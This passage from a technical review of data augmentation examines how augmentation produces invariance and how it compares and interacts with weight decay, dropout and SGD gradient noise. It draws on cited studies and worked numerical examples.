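A network can only learn as much invariance from augmentation as it can represent. Rommel, Moreau and Gramfort (2022), in *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers*, built a task to show this. Each input was a noisy ten-second wave with a frequency within 0.5 hertz of 2, 4, 6 or 8 hertz, and the network had to name the nearest of these four. They trained very small fully connected networks of several sizes on 400 waves, augmented with random frequency shifts of up to 0.5 hertz. All the networks became considerably more invariant, but the smallest ended up less invariant than the larger ones, even though the augmentation matched the true symmetry of the task. The one-weight network in the proofs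 fails to become invariant for the same reason.

Rommel and colleagues avoid this limit with AugNet, which learns the transformations and averages the network's predictions over several random copies of the input during both training and prediction. Networks of every size became almost perfectly invariant. AugNet also outperformed ordinary augmentation while using a network a third of the size, although averaging ten copies requires ten passes through the network for each prediction. On CIFAR-10, its networks were again more invariant than those trained with ordinary augmentation, but no more accurate (93.2 per cent, against 93.6 for flips and crops).

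Duan and Montúfar found the opposite effect of size when they extended their MNIST experiments to two-layer networks with nonlinear activation functions, trained on 1,000 or 5,000 digits. Networks with more parameters had more trouble learning invariance from the data. Both results could hold at different network sizes, since a tiny network lacks the capacity to treat all copies of a digit alike, while a large one can fit the training copies in many ways and may need more data to learn a fit that also treats copies of new digits alike.

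### Invariance on unfamiliar data

To test how well learned invariance holds up when the inputs change, Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended their digits with pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the transformations changed the output probabilities. The networks trained with augmentation alone quickly became less invariant, even when only a little clothing was mixed in. The networks with built-in invariance or the explicit penalty stayed nearly invariant throughout. Those with built-in invariance also kept more of their original accuracy than the augmented ones, while those with the penalty did so for shifts but not for rotations.

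Some of this deterioration may have been present from the start but hidden by confident predictions. Suppose that rotating an image raises a network's logit for one of two classes by 3 relative to the other. If that class's logit was already 7 higher, its probability rises only from 0.9991 to 0.99995. If the two logits were equal, as they might be for a blend of a digit and a shirt, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The logits of the augmented networks already varied greatly on ordinary digits, so unfamiliar images may have exposed this variation more than they created it.

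Duan and Montúfar checked this result and concluded that learned invariance is "fairly robust". They used squared loss, which keeps pushing the logits of all copies towards the same target, and they measured the variance of the outputs relative to their scale. Either choice could explain the difference. Kvinge and colleagues reached an intermediate conclusion. On unfamiliar datasets, the features of networks trained on rotated digits were much more invariant than those of networks with random weights, and nearly as invariant as those of the networks with built-in symmetry.

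Their output measurements gave the opposite ranking. On unfamiliar data, the networks with random weights had far more invariant output probabilities than either kind of trained network. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that an untrained network responds very little to its input. A small change in the output can therefore mean either that the network has learned to be invariant to orientation or that it is insensitive to most of what is in the picture.

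The explicit penalty may have worked partly by making the networks less sensitive to input changes in general. Moskalev and colleagues measured the largest amount by which a small change in the input could alter the output, and found it considerably lower in networks with an invariance penalty than in those with augmentation alone. This held for three versions of the penalty, all of which also reduced accuracy. They also prove that minimising the penalty in a linear model never increases this maximum, but the proof explains less than they suggest, because the weights shrink only in the direction in which the transformation moves the input. The evidence for a general loss of sensitivity comes from their experiments on networks with several layers.

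That loss of sensitivity would explain why the penalty lowered accuracy on rotated digits by six points, even though the network with built-in invariance shows that full invariance does no harm on this task. The strength of the penalty matters too. Moskalev and colleagues raised it until saliency similarity reached at least 0.95, without regard to accuracy, while Hernández-García and colleagues used a milder term that left accuracy intact.

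### Layer-by-layer scores from 2026

Lin, Farrahi and Cai applied their subspace scores to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with and without mild geometric augmentation (rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5 per cent and rescaling of up to 10 per cent). They measured the networks' responses to the same kinds of transformation on test images. In the deepest layer, augmentation raised the invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41 and the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62. It raised invariance throughout the network, and deeper ResNets behaved similarly. In a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, augmentation doubled the invariance score at the narrowest layer from 0.09 to 0.18. In the early layers that rebuild the full-size picture, it mainly raised equivariance, which suits segmentation because the labels have to move with the image.

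Lin, Farrahi and Cai interpret the classification result as evidence that augmentation strengthens both invariance and equivariance, with no trade-off. But the invariance score is the equivariance score with each correlation multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, so stronger correlations raise both. Dividing the invariance score by the equivariance score gives the average alignment of the paired patterns, which was 0.62 without augmentation and 0.66 with it. Nearly all of the gain in measured invariance therefore came from stronger correlations between the original and transformed activations, rather than from better alignment.

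The alignment factor can overstate invariance because it describes each matrix of activations in terms of that matrix's own main patterns. If a transformation only rearranges positions, as an exact mirror flip of every feature map would, the patterns move with the activations, and the descriptions before and after the transformation match. By the published formula, such a layer can score 1 for invariance although every map has changed. In a validation test with rotations, shifts and rescaling, which also blur the maps or cut off their edges, however, the invariance score fell sharply while equivariance stayed above 0.85.

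The scores also show a different effect of depth from Azulay and Weiss's results, because the two methods measure different things. In the ResNets, invariance scores increased from the early layers to the deep ones. Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the activations of successive layers, and found that a one-pixel shift changed the decision less than 5 per cent of the time for early layers and more often for later ones. An early feature map moves with the picture, so it has a low invariance score, but a classifier can ignore the movement, for instance by summing each map over all positions. Deeper layers skip more positions, so a one-pixel shift can make a response vanish instead of move.

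### Smooth paths as strength increases

Sweeps of a few settings show whether stronger augmentation has more effect, but not whether the network changes gradually. He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, varied the strength in fine steps and compared the resulting networks using 10,000 unaugmented CIFAR-10 test images. In any layer, the activations for these images form a cloud of 10,000 points. Two networks can have identical clouds that merely point in different directions, because the units of a layer have no fixed order or orientation. He and colleagues therefore shift the clouds to a common centre, scale them to the same size and rotate one to match the other as closely as possible. If $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the centred and scaled activations, and $O$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, the remaining distance is the angle

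$$\rho=\arccos\Big(\max_{O}\ \mathrm{Tr}\big(Z_2^\top Z_1O\big)\Big)$$

A series of ResNet-18 networks started from the same random seed, and each trained on images with a different strength of added noise. When plotted by the distances between them, the networks lay along a smooth path in order of noise strength. A second series confined the noise to a square patch and varied both the patch's width and the noise strength. These networks formed a surface with one direction for patch width and another for noise strength. Without the rotation step the order disappeared, even though all the networks had started from the same weights.

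The order was regular enough to predict the training strength. He and colleagues left out one network at a time, fitted a ridge regression to the aligned activations of the others, and predicted the strength used for the missing one. The predictions were close to the true values. Augmentation strength therefore has a graded effect on how a network represents untransformed images. However, the experiment does not measure invariance, because it includes no transformed copies, and the cloud of activations can change shape without the network becoming more invariant.

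He and colleagues also trained networks with eight types of augmentation, such as rotation, cropping and conversion to grey, at four strengths each. The paths for different types left the unaugmented network at angles of about 60 to 81 degrees to one another. Random directions in a space with about a million dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, so He and colleagues suggest that the smaller angles may reflect a real similarity between augmentations. But all the paths start from the same network, and any three networks at equal distances from one another form a triangle with angles of about 60 degrees or slightly more, even if they have nothing in common. Random variation between training runs could therefore produce angles in this range. Averaging the predictions of networks trained with two different types of augmentation improved accuracy more when the angle between their paths was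 wider.

One study judged the size of augmentation's effect by comparing it with the effect of changing the random seed. It measured the distance between augmented and unaugmented networks trained with the same seed, and the distance between two networks trained with the same augmentation but different seeds. When the augmentation added noise to a patch, the two distances were similar at low noise levels for both a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. The distance due to augmentation became clearly larger than the distance due to the seed at a noise level of around 0.2. Without augmentation the first distance is zero by definition, so even slight noise led training to a solution about as different as a new seed would have produced.

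Comparing weakly augmented networks with only one seed per setting can lead researchers to mistake differences between seeds for effects of augmentation. This risk is smaller for summary scores than for whole representations. Quiroga and colleagues trained 30 networks with the same augmentation but different seeds, and the average invariance of each layer hardly varied between them.

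## Comparing and combining augmentation with weight decay

If augmentation regularises a model, an ordinary regulariser should be able to replace part of its effect, and the best strength of each should depend on how much of the other is present. Weight decay is the natural one to test, because most image networks already use it. In a teaching example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learns to tell pluses from circles using only 12 images. It fits all 12 in every case, but its accuracy on new images is 72.7 per cent without regularisation, 84.0 with weight decay, and 95.3 with 20 flipped or slightly rotated copies of each image. The example uses only one strength of each method, so it isn't enough to rank them.

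### Two penalties on the same weights

Take a linear model with squared loss and an augmentation whose copies average out to the original input. Weight decay of size $d$ adds $d\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the average loss, so $d$ is half of the strength $\gamma$ defined earlier. With both methods, the objective is

$$\frac1n\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2+w^\top C\,w+d\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

and the weights that minimise it are

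$$\hat w=(X^\top X+nC+nd\,I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

As in the kernel derivation, weight decay penalises every direction in weight space equally, while augmentation penalises only the directions that its transformations perturb. In this model, adding weight decay to augmentation is equivalent to adding independent noise of variance $d$ to every feature, by the ridge equivalence. But weight decay can only reproduce the effect of an augmentation that perturbs all features equally and independently.

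Weight decay penalises all weights equally but shrinks some more than others. In a direction where $X^\top X$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$, it multiplies the least-squares weight by $\lambda/(\lambda+nd)$. If $nd=4$, a direction with $\lambda=40$ keeps 91 per cent of its weight and one with $\lambda=4$ keeps 50 per cent. Weight decay therefore shrinks weights least in the directions where the training data vary most, whether or not those directions help predict the labels. For example, if brightness varies widely in a set of photographs but is unrelated to the labels, weight decay barely shrinks the weight on brightness, whereas augmentation with random brightness changes shrinks it.

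The two penalties also behave differently in classifiers and deep networks. Under the logistic loss, the variance penalty fades as predictions become confident, while weight decay keeps its strength. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread. Doubling the weights that feed into a batch-normalised layer leaves its output unchanged, so weight decay on those weights doesn't restrict the function directly. It affects training by shrinking the weights, because a step of a given size changes the direction of small weights more than that of large ones. Researchers describe this with an effective learning rate of $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$, which rises as the weights shrink. The variance penalty depends only on the outputs, so rescaling these weights does not alter it.

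### The two-feature model with both

The earlier two-feature model shows how the strengths interact. It has four inputs $(s,u)$ with labels $s+0.5u$ plus noise of variance 1, and the augmentation adds jitter of variance $t$ to $u$. Weight decay of size $d$ divides the least-squares weight on $s$ by $1+d$, and the two methods together divide the weight on $u$ by $1+d+t$. The total expected squared error is

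$$\frac{0.25+d^2}{(1+d)^2}+\frac{0.25+0.25\,(d+t)^2}{(1+d+t)^2}$$

| Setting | Error from $s$ | Error from $u$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Jitter 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Weight decay 0.4 (best alone) | 0.209 | 0.148 | 0.357 |
| Weight decay 0.25, jitter 0.75 (best pair) | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| Weight decay 1 | 0.313 | 0.125 | 0.438 |
| Weight decay 1, jitter 1 | 0.313 | 0.139 | 0.451 |

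With weight decay alone, the best single value for both weights is 0.4, although the weight on $s$ would do best with 0.25 and the weight on $u$ with 1. Adding jitter provides the extra shrinkage for the weight on $u$, so the best weight decay falls to 0.25. For any weight decay $d$ below 1, the best jitter is $1-d$.

The last two rows show that comparing models at a single weight decay can mislead. A weight decay of 1 lowers the plain model's error from 0.500 to 0.438 but raises the jittered model's from 0.375 to 0.451. A weight decay of 0.25 lowers the jittered model's error to 0.327, so someone who tried only 1 might wrongly conclude that augmentation makes weight decay unnecessary.

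### Removing weight decay and dropout

Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, tested whether augmentation could replace weight decay and dropout in convolutional image networks. They trained All-CNN, a Wide-ResNet and DenseNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in eight combinations of architecture and dataset. They trained each network either with both weight decay and dropout, at the strengths in its original publication, or with neither. They compared these settings without augmentation, with light augmentation (flips and shifts of up to 10 per cent), and with a heavier scheme that added rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, shear, rescaling, and changes of contrast and brightness.

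They measured gains relative to the accuracy of the network with no augmentation, weight decay or dropout, so a rise from 80 to 88 per cent counts as a 10 per cent gain. Augmentation alone gave an average gain of 8.57 per cent across the two schemes. Augmentation with weight decay and dropout gave 7.90, and weight decay and dropout without augmentation gave 3.02. The first two figures are close, given that gains varied by several points between cases. The third excludes the Wide-ResNet on ImageNet, where weight decay and dropout lowered accuracy by 6.22 per cent. Including it would reduce the average to about 1.9.

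The individual accuracies are more informative than these averages. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, from adding weight decay and dropout at each level of augmentation.

| Network and dataset | No augmentation | Light | Heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | +5.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | +1.9 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-100 | +8.5 | +1.6 | −0.7 |
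| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | +3.5 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| All-CNN, ImageNet | +1.6 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Wide-ResNet, ImageNet | −6.6 | −1.0 | −2.5 |

In the first five rows, the benefit of weight decay and dropout shrinks as augmentation gets stronger, and in four of them it becomes negative. We would expect this if the methods substitute for one another, but also if augmentation acts as extra data, because a model with more data needs less regularisation of any kind.

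Hernández-García and König also report runs with dropout alone but none with weight decay alone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay. For the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, accuracy was 91.47 per cent with dropout alone and 91.44 with both dropout and weight decay, so adding weight decay to dropout didn't help there. They also averaged each network's predictions over ten lightly augmented copies of every test image, which probably favours networks trained on such copies.

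Hernández-García and König measured how much of its full-data accuracy each network kept when trained on less data. With augmentation and half the data, networks without weight decay and dropout kept 91.6 per cent on average, and those with them kept 88.8 per cent. With augmentation and a tenth of the data, the figures were 68.1 and 61.2 per cent. Without augmentation, on half the data, the figures were 88.1 and 83.2 per cent. They conclude that explicit regularisation, such as weight decay and dropout, can be detrimental.

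That conclusion partly reflects the measure, which compares each model with its own full-data accuracy, and this was higher for the regularised models. In absolute terms, weight decay and dropout still helped the unaugmented All-CNN and Wide-ResNet at both sizes. The All-CNN trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 reached 67.2 per cent with them and 61.0 without. The two regularisers harmed both networks when only 1 per cent of the images remained. With heavier augmentation and a tenth of the data, removing them raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

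The largest differences came from changing the depth of All-CNN while keeping the same weight decay and dropout. With light augmentation, adding three layers lowered the regularised network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.3 to 85.0 per cent, while the accuracy of the network without weight decay or dropout rose slightly to 93.5 per cent.

### The objection about tuning

Hernández-García and König kept the original training settings throughout, which biases the comparison in both directions. The learning rate, for example, was chosen for networks with weight decay and dropout, which puts networks without them at a disadvantage. In their first paper on the question, *Do Deep Nets Really Need Weight Decay and Dropout?* (2018), they report that a higher learning rate worked better once they removed regularisation and augmentation. They argue that the augmented networks did well despite unfavourable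 settings, which strengthens their case.

But the same researchers had also chosen the strengths of weight decay and dropout for the original networks, with light augmentation and all the training images. Nobody retuned them for heavier augmentation, for a tenth of the data, or for a deeper All-CNN. In *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (2018), Hernández-García and König acknowledge that adapting these values might improve the regularised models, though it would take considerable time. Their results therefore show that weight decay and dropout at a fixed strength can become useless or harmful as augmentation increases, but not that the best strength is zero. As in the two-feature model, a smaller amount might still have helped.

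They also claim that augmentation needs no such adjustment, because the right transformations depend on the type of data and not on the network. One scheme did work tolerably at several depths and dataset sizes, which is a practical advantage. But the claim is too strong if it means that the best strength stays the same. In the RandAugment experiments, the best magnitude rose with the width of the network and changed with the number of images.

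### Is augmentation an explicit regulariser?

Hernández-García and König also proposed a narrower definition of explicit regularisation. Zhang and co-authors had argued in 2017 that networks still predict reasonably well without explicit regularisation, in which they included augmentation, weight decay and dropout. Hernández-García and König call a technique explicit only if it is designed solely to limit a model's effective capacity, roughly the range of functions it can fit in practice. They call reductions in overfitting that come from the architecture, the data or the training algorithm implicit. They classify augmentation as implicit because, they argue, it increases the number of examples without changing capacity. They acknowledge that this increase is not literal, since the copies are not independent examples.

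A Portuguese-language review, *Regularização, aprendizagem profunda e interdisciplinaridade em problemas inversos mal-postos* (2025), defines explicit regularisation differently, as any method that adds a term to the objective. Under this definition weight decay is explicit and augmentation, as usually coded, is not, although for squared loss the augmented objective still contains a variance penalty. According to *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026), researchers commonly describe the random splitting of words into different pieces as both regularisation and data augmentation.

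The argument about capacity matters in practice, but it seems wrong. Suppose a training set contains a photograph and its mirror image with different labels, because someone mislabelled one of them. A large network can fit both without augmentation. With random flips at probability one half, each picture appears equally often with both labels, so no network can fit them both. Augmentation therefore makes some labellings impossible to fit, while weight decay only penalises some functions. Fitting distorted copies may also use up a small network's capacity, which would explain why the narrow networks in the RandAugment experiments did best with mild distortions.

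Hernández-García and König treat weight decay and data augmentation as different in kind, but they weaken this distinction by citing Bishop to argue that weight decay is equivalent to training with small input noise, the simplest augmentation. Bishop's penalty, however, applies to the slope of the output with respect to the inputs, which is the same as weight decay only for a linear model.

### Less weight decay alongside other regularisers

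In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) answered part of the tuning objection by varying weight decay while adding other regularisers. They trained a ResNet-50 and the much deeper ResNet-200 on ImageNet with a weight decay of either $10^{-4}$ or $4\times10^{-5}$. The other regularisers were RandAugment, label smoothing (which trains towards slightly uncertain labels), dropout, and stochastic depth (which skips layers at random). The table gives accuracy on held-out images, averaged over two runs.

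| Network | Other regularisers | Decay $10^{-4}$ | Decay $4\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment, label smoothing | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-50 | The same plus dropout | 82.2% | 82.7% |
| ResNet-200 | None | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| ResNet-200 | RandAugment, label smoothing | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| ResNet-200 | The same plus dropout and stochastic depth | 85.3% | 85.5% |

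Without other regularisers, the stronger weight decay was better by about a point. With RandAugment and label smoothing, it was still slightly better. When dropout was added too, the weaker weight decay did better. This shift is in the direction the two-feature model predicts, but the results do not support removing weight decay altogether.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The held-out set contained about 25,000 images, so the ResNet-200's final advantage of 0.2 points amounts to about 50 images. In a separate experiment that added techniques to a ResNet-200 one at a time, Bello and colleagues found that lowering weight decay gained 1.5 points, more than any other single change. That experiment used different test images, but this hardly seems enough to explain the gap between the two results. Testing only two values of weight decay isn't enough to find the best one, and the table doesn't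 separate the effects of RandAugment and label smoothing because they always appear together.

Learning rate, like augmentation, can change the best weight decay. *A disciplined approach to neural network hyper-parameters* (2018) found that the best weight decay for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 was smaller when large learning rates were already regularising the network. If a study changes augmentation and learning rate together, either one could therefore be responsible for a shift in the best weight decay.

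### When each one acts during training

In the two-feature model, it makes no difference when we apply a regulariser, as long as it is present at the end. If we switched off the jitter halfway through training, the weights would go on to converge to the ordinary least-squares solution. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, found that deep networks behave differently. They trained ResNet-18 and All-CNN networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 passes through the data (epochs), applying either weight decay or augmentation by crops and flips for only part of the run and keeping the other on throughout.

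Switching off augmentation or weight decay after about 100 epochs did not measurably reduce accuracy, although the weights kept changing. Starting weight decay late gave almost no benefit. With weight decay from the start, the ResNet-18 had a test error of about 5 per cent on CIFAR-10. Delaying it by 50 epochs raised the error to about 7 per cent, roughly the same as with no weight decay. Applying weight decay for only 50 epochs raised accuracy by 1.92 points over the first 50 epochs, 1.39 points over epochs 25 to 75, and 0.24 points over epochs 50 to 100.

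Golatkar and colleagues say that both regularisers act mainly early in training, but their results support this better for weight decay than for augmentation. A 50-epoch period of augmentation had about the same effect wherever it fell in the run, except in networks without batch normalisation, where the middle epochs mattered most. Early augmentation can be enough, but starting later still helps.

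The experiment is hard to explain if weight decay works by changing the best final solution. A network can finish training with weight decay and still generalise as badly as one that never had it. This is probably because a large network has many solutions with near-zero training loss, and early training determines which group of them it reaches.

Golatkar and colleagues found that weight decay raised the accuracy of their ResNet-18 by almost two points on top of crops and flips, whereas Hernández-García and König found that weight decay and dropout added at most 0.3 points to lightly augmented networks on CIFAR-10. The studies used different architectures and treated dropout differently, and the learning rate may also matter. In a network with batch normalisation, removing weight decay lets the weights grow, which lowers the effective learning rate. If the learning rate is not raised to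 compensate, some of the loss in accuracy comes from smaller steps, so here the lack of retuning would favour weight decay.

### What each method does to the weights

Another way to compare the methods is to look at the trained weights. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2024), in *Data Diversity as Implicit Regularization*, studied the spectrum of each layer, meaning the eigenvalues of $W^\top W/n$, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix and $n$ is its number of rows. Two of their measures, the sum of the eigenvalues and the largest eigenvalue, describe the spectrum's scale. The other two describe its shape, measuring how quickly the large eigenvalues thin out and how evenly the total is spread. For example, the spectra $(4,1)$ and $(2.5,2.5)$ have the same sum but different shapes.

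They fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained model that links images to text, on four image datasets, and BERT, a language model, on 3,000 tweets. They also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. They compared four dropout rates, six weight decay strengths and, for images, ten kinds of augmentation, including added noise and RandAugment.

Weight decay reduced the overall scale in every layer. Dropout and augmentation raised it slightly in the early layers and lowered it in the later ones, with a sharp fall in the last. The differences in scale were statistically significant but those in shape were not, although dropout and augmentation also looked more alike in shape. Ba and colleagues conclude that augmentation regularises more like dropout than weight decay.

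This agrees with the formal comparison, since dropout applied to the inputs is random masking, which is itself an augmentation, and its penalty depends on the data. But the measured resemblance is weaker evidence than it appears, because the effects of dropout and augmentation were both small compared with that of weight decay, and two small effects will look alike next to a large one. Ba and colleagues also argue that augmentation adds variance to the data, which raises the sum of the data's eigenvalues, and infer that every eigenvalue rises. This doesn't follow. In the two-feature model, jitter of variance 1 raises the eigenvalue for $u$ from 4 to 8 on average and leaves the one for $s$ at 4. Augmentation differs from weight decay in leaving some directions unchanged.

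Ba and colleagues also combined the methods, adding weak or strong weight decay and dropout to each augmentation while fine-tuning CLIP on photographs of cars. The combinations gave weights of smaller scale and more evenly spread spectra than augmentation alone. The researchers call this an enhanced regularising effect, but a change in the spectrum doesn't show that the combination predicts better.

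Ba and colleagues' accuracy results show no clear advantage for augmentation over weight decay. They fine-tuned CLIP on photographs and tested it on other styles, such as clip art and sketches. On the DomainNet collection, average accuracy on the other styles was 51.0 per cent without regularisation, 52.5 averaged over the six weight decays and 52.4 averaged over the ten augmentations. The best single result, 54.8, came from weight decay. They nevertheless write that augmentation significantly improves on weight decay in such tests.

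The total size of the weights is an unreliable sign of regularisation. Bello and colleagues cite evidence that augmentation shrinks the weights, which would make weight decay partly redundant. Hernández-García and König found the opposite. In the Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or dropout, the norm of the weights was 139 without augmentation, 154 with the light scheme and 170 with the heavier one. When they removed nearly all the batch normalisation, most of this growth disappeared, and the norms were 120, 123 and 125. With batch normalisation, each plain gradient step lengthens the weights a little. A network trained with augmentation keeps making mistakes to learn from, so its weights probably grow for longer. Larger weights in a network with batch normalisation need not mean a more complicated function.

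### Comparisons from 2026

Most of the direct comparisons date from 2018 to 2021 and used convolutional networks. Newer work has not settled how to tune the two methods together. Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026), in *Regularisation in neural networks*, tested nine regularisers on ten datasets, five of images and five of numerical records, with 15 runs per setting. They tuned each regulariser separately, so the study can't show how the best weight decay changes under augmentation, and they call for more research on such interactions. Weight decay significantly improved results only on numerical data. Random rotation of up to 180 degrees either way gave no significant gain on images, and on a set of shoe photographs it lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.52 to 0.37.

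Rotation was a poor representative of augmentation here. Opperman and colleagues chose image datasets in which rotating an image doesn't change its label, but the rotated images can still be unlike any in the test set. They also used full rotation, the strongest possible setting, without tuning the angle.

Sweeping the strength of weight decay can strengthen a comparison with augmentation. *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (2026) used such a sweep to test whether adding low-resolution images to a small set of sharp ones merely regularises the network. On CIFAR-10, with 10 per cent of the images at full resolution, it tried 12 strengths of weight decay with five random seeds each, and none matched the best result from adding low-resolution images. Low-resolution images of new objects are extra data, not augmentation, so the result does not transfer directly, but the same sweep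 would test whether augmentation does more than a well-tuned penalty. The study's vision transformer was much more sensitive to weight decay than its convolutional network, so a value borrowed from one architecture could distort a comparison in the other.

Language models can overfit severely. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million weights repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Without augmentation, its loss on new text reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes and then rose. Replacing input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.912 at a replacement rate of 5 per cent, 3.841 at 15 per cent and 3.865 at 30 per cent.

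The best replacement rate fell when they added two other augmentations, reading half the sequences backwards and sometimes predicting a token further ahead. With these in place, replacing 5 per cent of the tokens gave 3.805, the best result of all, while 15 per cent, the best rate alone, gave 3.879. Similarly, weight decay of 0.4 is too strong once jitter is present in the two-feature model. Weight decay stayed at 0.033 in the token-replacement comparisons, so they do not show whether its best value would also have fallen.

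## Separating augmentation from gradient noise

Unlike weight decay, random augmentation adds noise to every training step as well as changing the objective, so an accuracy gain could come from either effect. Fort and colleagues separate the two by raising the augmentation multiplicity, the number of augmented copies of each image in a batch. This reduces the noise without changing the objective.

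### Two sources of noise in one batch

Suppose a batch contains $b$ distinct images with $r$ random copies of each. If training draws images and copies independently, the variance of the batch gradient is

$$\frac{V_{\text{image}}}{b}+\frac{V_{\text{copy}}}{b\,r}$$

$V_{\text{image}}$ is the variance between images' gradients after we average each image's gradient over its copies, and $V_{\text{copy}}$ is the variance between the gradients of copies of the same image. Suppose a model has one weight and two training images. The copies of one image give gradients of 1 and 3, and the copies of the other give 5 and 7, so $V_{\text{image}}=4$ and $V_{\text{copy}}=1$. The gradient of a batch with one copy of one image has a variance of 5. Adding a second random copy of the same image lowers this to 4.5, while adding a copy of a second, independently drawn image lowers it to 2.5.

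The choice of augmented copies accounts for much more of the gradient noise as training proceeds. Hoffer, Ben-Nun and colleagues (2019), in *Augment your batch*, measured how strongly the gradient for a CIFAR-10 image correlates with the gradient for a flipped and cropped copy of it. In a ResNet-44, the correlation was 0.99 before training, 0.56 after five epochs and 0.13 at the end. For two different images of the same class, it was 0.99, 0.42 and 0.04. At the start, a second copy of an image adds almost no new information, and nearly all the noise comes from the choice of images. By the end, the gradients for two copies of one image differ almost as much as those for two separate images.

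### The penalty that finite steps add

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* compares real training steps with gradient flow to derive an approximate formula for the implicit penalty that finite steps add.

A finite step of gradient descent on one loss behaves like gradient flow on another loss that also penalises large gradients. For example, on the loss $\frac12aw^2$ with $\eta a=0.1$, one step multiplies the weight by 0.9, while gradient flow over the same time multiplies it by $e^{-0.1}\approx0.905$. Adding $\frac\eta4$ times the squared gradient to the loss raises its curvature by 5 per cent. Gradient flow on this modified loss multiplies the weight by $e^{-0.105}\approx0.900$, which matches the gradient descent step.

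In stochastic gradient descent the penalty applies to each batch separately. If one pass through the data consists of $m$ batches, and $L_k$ is the loss on batch $k$, the modified loss is

$$\tilde L(w)=L(w)+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lVert\nabla L_k(w)\rVert^2$$

The penalty comes from the order of the steps. Each batch's gradient depends on where the earlier batches have moved the weights, and over all possible orders each batch comes before every other one half the time. But no batch comes before itself, and the penalty accounts for these missing pairs. If we also average over the ways of dividing the data into batches of size $B$, and $B$ is much smaller than the dataset, the modified loss is approximately

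$$L(w)+\frac\eta4\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert^2+\frac{\eta}{4B}\,\Gamma(w)$$

where $\Gamma$ is the variance of the gradient between individual examples. The last term favours weights at which the examples agree about which way to move. Its strength depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which fits the common observation that small batches and large learning rates have similar benefits.

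The formula has no separate term for augmentation. If we treat every copy as an example, the augmented objective replaces $L$, and $\Gamma/B$ becomes the two-part variance above, with $V_{\text{copy}}$ as the new part. This extension is only heuristic, because the derivation assumes that each pass uses every example exactly once, which fresh random copies do not satisfy. The derivation also describes the average over shuffles, not any single run.

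Augmentation may also make the penalty last longer. When a model fits every example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero, and so is the penalty. Because the penalty is the same for every perfect fit, it can only influence which one training approaches. Fitting every distorted copy is harder than fitting the originals, so augmentation keeps the gradients away from zero for longer.

The researchers tested the penalty by adding it to the loss explicitly. They trained a narrow Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs, with flips, crops and weight decay throughout. At a learning rate of $2^{-9}$, too small for the implicit penalty to have much effect, adding the explicit penalty raised test accuracy. The best coefficient was $2^{-6}$, which was also the best learning rate without the explicit penalty. Without the explicit penalty, the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy was 16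 times the one that fitted the training data best, but adding the penalty made the two equal. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the penalty and test accuracy changed as a result.

They also took several small steps on each batch before moving to the next, which keeps the noise the same to first order in the learning rate but weakens the penalty. Test accuracy fell from 93.5 per cent with one step per batch to 88.8 per cent with 16, even though the networks trained for the same number of epochs or more updates. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the size of the steps as well as the amount of noise.

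The approximation is least reliable at practical settings. It assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches per epoch is small, but with batches of 32 from 50,000 images and a learning rate of $2^{-6}$, that product is about 24. The higher-order terms that the formula leaves out could therefore be large, although the match between the best coefficient and the best learning rate is encouraging.

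### Linear regression with fading augmentation

In linear regression, we can follow the objective and the gradient noise separately. Hanin and Sun (2020), in *How Data Augmentation affects Optimization for Linear Regression*, let the augmentation strength change during training, so each step samples the gradient of a different objective. With Gaussian input noise of variance $\sigma_t^2$ at step $t$, that objective is the ridge objective, which is the average squared error plus $\sigma_t^2\lVert w\rVert^2$.

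The target of training therefore moves as the augmentation changes. Hanin and Sun prove that training converges, for any type of augmentation, under three conditions: the total distance that the target moves is finite, the learning rates don't shrink so quickly that the weights stop short of the target, and the total variance of the steps is finite. When the augmentation stays fixed, only the last two are needed, and these are the classical Robbins–Monro conditions for stochastic optimisation.

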